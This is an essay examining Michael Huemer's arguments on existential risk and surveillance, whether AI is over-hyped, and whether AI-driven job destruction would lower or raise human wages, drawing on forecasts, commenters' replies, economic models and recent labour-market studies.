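Even if we accept the calculation, it doesn't justify much coercion. A permanent surveillance state would burden the same 100 trillion lives. If it only removed a one-in-a-million risk, it would be worth having only if it made those lives worse by less than a millionth. A commenter called Yujiri similarly argued that tyranny could do more harm than it prevented by making every future life worse. Huemer therefore needs to show a much larger risk, and he argues for one from the way technology develops.

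Huemer says that as technology advances, it becomes more potent and cheaper to use, and it remains "pervertable" (people can turn it to bad ends). Jet airliners carry hundreds of people across oceans, for example, but the energy in their fuel also made the attacks of 11 September 2001 possible. If these trends continue long enough, he says, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. He imagines a home genetic engineering device that could produce an adorable, long-lived kitten or a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS.

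Somebody would then use it. Huemer thinks people vary, and that 8 billion of them will include someone who thinks destroying the world is a good idea, though he doesn't think people are evil in general. As an illustration, if each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of using the device in a given year, the chance that nobody used it that year would be about 0.03%.

He considers three remedies:

- **Restricting dangerous technologies.** This has worked so far because there are few of them, chiefly nuclear weapons. With many more, we might not know in advance which to control.
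- **Building defences.** We might not foresee the threats, and destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He recalls that when the Soviet Union considered a missile defence system, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that America would simply build more missiles.
- **Monitoring everyone at all times**, government officials included, so that others can step in when someone starts trying to destroy the world.

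He left a fourth place blank for readers to fill in. When some suggested better moral education or genetic changes to human character, he answered that people still commit suicide and murder, even though evolution has programmed us to survive and culture teaches us not to kill. Such measures make these acts rare, but not rare enough if 8 billion people can each end the world. Another reader proposed putting monitoring software in the dangerous machines instead of watching people, but Huemer thought someone would disable it. He agreed that settling other planets would make us much harder to wipe out, but expects world-destroying technology to arrive first.

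Several readers said that governments are the greatest danger. Huemer agreed that they create existential risks but thought individuals would create more. If everyone had a doomsday device, he was almost certain that humanity would be gone within a year, whereas the largest governments could probably keep one for a long time without using it, because nearly everyone in any large group wants to live. He did not answer a harder objection from a reader named Brian, who pointed out that Huemer's book on political authority had argued that armies would dwindle under anarchism because defence is cheaper than attack, and that he was now saying the opposite. Perhaps conquering a country is harder than defending it while killing its people is easier than protecting them, but Huemer would need to make that argument.

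Two commenters directed Huemer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. We have not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, but we can't put one back once it is drawn. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, we will at some point draw one, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom covers more dangers than Huemer does, including weapons that would give states a strong incentive to strike first. His emphasis on global governance also exposes a gap in Huemer's third remedy, since a country that watched all its own citizens would still be vulnerable to the citizens of other countries.

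AI could hasten this problem even if it never has desires. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it will give people power and make it easy for them to create dangerous technologies. He says some people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Huemer doesn't make that mistake, but his prediction that AI is more likely to save us than to kill us is hard to reconcile with his earlier post, where he says that an AI able to work out how to save lives could also work out how to destroy them, and that attackers usually have the advantage over defenders. If both are true, an AI that could cure a pandemic might also help someone start one that is harder to stop.

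The argument is awkward for a libertarian because it doesn't depend on political authority. Huemer already allows coercion to prevent extreme consequences, as when one passenger forces the others to bail out a sinking lifeboat, and extinction is the most extreme consequence. He also can't easily leave the job to the market. Stopping a would-be destroyer benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing, so private companies would have too little reason to provide the protection. He told readers that the existing government was unlikely to disappear soon and that the practical question was what it should do.

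The best libertarian reply is that force is justified only if it would work. Eric Hanneken, another commenter, doubted that tyranny would delay humanity's end for long. In the invented numbers above, about eight people a year would try to destroy the world. A surveillance state that stopped 99% of them would miss one roughly every twelve years. To give humanity a reasonable chance of lasting a million years, it could miss no more than about one in eight million. Surveillance that good seems unattainable, though a few extra decades might be enough to build defences or settle another planet.

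## Does he think AI is over-hyped, and will it destroy jobs?

Huemer thinks AI is over-hyped, and he would be glad if it destroyed a lot of jobs. As evidence of hype, he points to old forecasts that came true late or not at all, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's progress. His case for job destruction is stronger, though it depends on there always being useful work that people can do and machines can't.

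### Forecasts that came true late

In his 2023 Fake Noûs post about extinction, Huemer says that AI researchers have a history of exaggerated predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Huemer also quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Huemer later added a note that this quotation may be bogus.

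Both of the 1958 predictions have come true. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the forecast. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. For readers who think that theorem is too minor to count, a mathematician at Anthropic used AI in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, linked to a report of the news on Daily Nous.

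Huemer's last example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that personal computers would match the brain's computing power by 2020, that AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, and that people would be uploading themselves by the end of the 2030s. Only the first deadline had passed when Huemer wrote. A computer passes the Turing test if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the program for the human 73% of the time. That was a short test, but it came four years before Kurzweil's deadline. Even so, Kurzweil's overall record is poor. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, danluu describes an earlier check of futurists' predictions, including Kurzweil's, which found them generally wrong in both results and reasoning.

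Huemer took most of his quotations from Wikipedia. People remember predictions like these because they failed so badly, and a list of skeptics' predictions can look just as bad. Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI skeptic, said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". According to danluu's figures, Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and another 30% in the first half of 2026.

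### Over-hyped or under-hyped?

In a later post, "Is AI Over-Hyped?", Huemer answered yes. One of its headings is "It Couldn't Very Well Be Under-Hyped", presumably because some people already say that AI will end poverty or end the human race, which are hard claims to exceed. An admirer replied in *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype* that AI is under-hyped overall and that people hype the wrong things, such as its use of water and electricity. Huemer's heading doesn't rule this out, because most people can expect far too little of AI even if some predictions are as extreme as possible.

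The reply relies on two trends. The length of the tasks that AI can do consistently had been doubling about every seven months and had reached several hours. The number of AI models that could run at once was growing 25-fold a year. If AI starts with two-hour tasks and their length keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach tasks that take a person a month of work, about 167 hours, in a little under four years. At half that speed, it will take seven and a half years. The reply concludes that AI will be able to replace most human researchers fairly soon even if progress slows.

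"Consistently" is a little too strong. The best-known measurements of this trend, by the research group METR, count a task as within reach when a model succeeds half the time, and most of the tasks involve software. Research also takes equipment and experiments, so 25 times as many AI researchers would not produce 25 times as many discoveries. But the argument doesn't depend on the trends continuing exactly, and so far progress has been faster than most people expected.

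In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Many readers had dismissed Todd's own March 2025 article as hype, but its figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 turned out too cautious. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. According to Todd, forecasters would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever these heads promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

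AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. By mid-August it had settled five and found only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk has since told an interviewer that this might happen by the end of 2026, according to *why smart people make weak arguments*, which adds that incentives mislead AI's critics as well as its promoters.

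The two scores are compatible. Counting hits and misses treats a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true, so it doesn't measure the size of the error. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured the error in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI automates programming and then rapidly becomes superintelligent. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. Simon and Newell's chess forecast took 39 years to come true instead of ten, which is about 26% of the predicted pace. Someone who discounted today's bold forecasts as heavily as the 1958 record suggests would have been badly wrong.

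So the reply has been more accurate about what AI can do. Its prediction that AI may bring the fastest economic growth in history is still unresolved. In May 2026 Huemer pointed out that financial markets and some economists expected only moderate growth over the next few years.

### Crying wolf

Huemer thinks people exaggerate dangers too. He says humans have an embarrassing history of crying wolf "about all kinds of things", linking to his post "The Doomsday Cult". He infers that the human mind has a strong bias towards predicting disaster, and thinks people should discount such predictions when they hear them or feel like making them.

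*dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) accurately describes American cults that set dates for the end of the world, and whose disappointed members often became more fervent when the date passed. But it also points out that genuine experts predict doom, and a cult's record is weak evidence about how reliable those experts are.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* objects that if any prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so the record would show only failures however dangerous the world was. The objection is sound for extinction, but most failed predictions were of lesser disasters. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. That didn't happen, and if it had, most of humanity would have survived to record it.

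People also make the opposite mistake. After engineers build dams that stop the small, regular floods, people build houses on the flood plain, so a rare large flood does more damage than it would have before. Even if Huemer is right about the bias, it doesn't show that disaster is unlikely. By his own probability theory, predictions that people would make whether or not disaster was coming are weak evidence. Ignoring them returns you to the probability you started with, which may not be low for a new technology.

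### In praise of job destruction

Mass unemployment is one of the disasters that people now predict from AI. Huemer responded in a Fake Noûs post of 16 May 2026, *In Praise of Job Destruction*, where he says his only worry is that AI might not be good enough to destroy many jobs.

Huemer starts with what he takes to be the usual fear, that if a machine halves the labour needed to make something, up to half the workers will lose their jobs and the rest will earn less. Consumers get lower prices, but we feel sorrier for the workers, so the machine seems bad. He replies with the history of farming. In the Middle Ages over 90% of people were farmers, and now under 5% are, because one farmer produces about as much as 100 did then. If people had not moved into other work, some 85% would now be unemployed.

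He then borrows an example from the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat. A child breaks a shopkeeper's window, and onlookers say this is good for the economy because the glazier will earn money and spend it. They forget that the shopkeeper could have spent the same money on something else, such as a book, and still had his window. Huemer argues that if destruction makes us poorer by leaving us with less stuff, then technology that produces more stuff makes us richer, even though some people lose work in both cases.

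That shows that the total grows, but not that everyone gets a share. Huemer accepts that some workers may end up worse off, possibly permanently, especially when only one industry changes. He shows a graph of English wages since 1200, which rise sharply with the industrial revolution. However, the economic historian Robert Allen has estimated that over the sixty years from 1780 to 1840, British output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%.

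Huemer uses Say's Law to explain why the lost jobs come back. The law holds that the total supply of goods and services equals the total demand for them. People ultimately pay for things with other things, and money is only an intermediary. To buy blueberries you must offer something of value, so whatever you produce is also your demand for what others produce. So when technology raises production, it also raises demand, including demand for labour. This is also why he thinks it is a mistake to defend the combine harvester by listing jobs in harvester repair, since needing a lot of repairs is a flaw in a machine.

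Huemer admits that demand can fall short when people hoard money and wages are slow to adjust, but he calls these effects small and short-term. That is hard to square with the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933 and unemployment stayed high for years. He is right, though, that this is not what people who fear AI are worried about. A more relevant limit of Say's Law is that it implies someone will spend the income from AI, but not that they will spend it on human labour. The owners of the machines could buy land and more machines instead.

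### If five people owned the robots

Huemer says it is very confused to worry that all the new wealth will go to about five people while everyone else starves. If Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, kept everything their robots made, the rest of us could go on growing food and sewing clothes for one another as we do now. If robot farms did replace human ones, people would have to be able to afford the food, or the farms would have no customers.

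The customers don't have to be the people who lost their jobs. If the richest tenth of the world, some 800 million people, owned the machines, they could sell to one another. The people who lost their jobs might not be able to go back to the old way of working either. Fruit pickers need land, and if robots get more fruit from an acre, the robots' owners can outbid the pickers for it. Huemer's reply works for people who already own what they need to make a living, but many people own little besides their ability to work.

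A commenter under the post suggests that everyone could own a robot and rent it out, or own a share in an AI company. This would solve the problem if everyone got a share before their labour lost its value, though Huemer couldn't easily support a tax to pay for it.

### Is an hour of work worth more as machines improve?

Huemer's boldest claim in *In Praise of Job Destruction* is that an hour of human work becomes more valuable, without limit, as machines come closer to doing every job. An invented example shows when this is true.

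Suppose it takes 100 different tasks to produce a basket of goods, and each takes a person one hour. At first people do all of them, so 100 hours of work earn one basket. Machines then learn the tasks one by one, and they do an hour's worth of human work at a cost of 0.002 baskets. Land is plentiful at first, workers can switch to any task that remains, and people want as many baskets as they can get. When machines do *k* of the tasks, they cost 0.002*k* baskets for each basket produced, and the rest pays for the remaining 100 − *k* hours of human work:

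hourly wage = (1 − 0.002*k*) / (100 − *k*)

| Tasks machines can do | Pay for 100 hours of human work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 basket |
| 50 | 1.8 baskets |
| 90 | 8.2 baskets |
| 99 | 80.2 baskets |
| 100 | at most 0.2 baskets |

Up to the 99th task, machines and people are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Every basket still requires some human work, and machines let each person help finish far more baskets. This is the situation Huemer describes. Once machines can do the last task, they become substitutes for people, and no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs. Pay drops to a fifth of its level before machines. Human and machine labour are now cheap and plentiful, so land becomes scarce, and its owners collect most of the value of each basket.

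Huemer says that if AI replaced all human jobs, scarcity would end, because our work could add nothing more. But employers stop hiring people once machines are cheaper, which may happen while goods are still far from free. The United States had over 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull as much as ever, and transport still cost money, but a tractor or truck did the work for less than it cost to keep a horse.

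Another commenter argues that people will always have some work, because even an AI can do only so many things at once. A doctor who is better than a receptionist at making appointments still hires the receptionist, to have more time for patients. That is a good reason to expect jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that they will pay enough to live on. In the example, people can still work for 0.2 baskets per 100 hours, which isn't enough if they need half a basket to survive.

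Economists have reached similar results with formal models. In 2024 Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled machines that take over increasingly complex tasks. If there is no limit to how complex human work can get, wages may rise forever, as Huemer expects. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may begin to fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. In a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, wages end up equal to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. These wages needn't be low if replacing a person takes a lot of expensive computing.

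Huemer answers that AI won't do literally everything, because people have found useful things to do after every earlier advance. But an AI, unlike a harvester, might learn the jobs that displaced workers move to. His optimism about wages therefore depends partly on his doubts about how capable AI will become, which are the weaker part of his case.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The failure of the most famous forecast of job losses from AI supports Huemer. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Hinton has since admitted the mistake, Bolt (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* on the conservative site Townhall. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, so a program that reads scans faster can make them more productive without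 replacing them.

Broader evidence from 2025 is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen 13% relative to the less exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms.

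The Danish study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT appeared, and it mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss a fall in hiring. The American one can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of other things that hit the same occupations, such as the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring. But older workers in those occupations kept their jobs, and the losses were concentrated where people used AI more to automate work than to assist with it. We would expect this pattern if AI were already replacing beginners but still helping experienced workers. The losses are also much smaller than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted. According to *why smart people make weak arguments*, he thinks AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.
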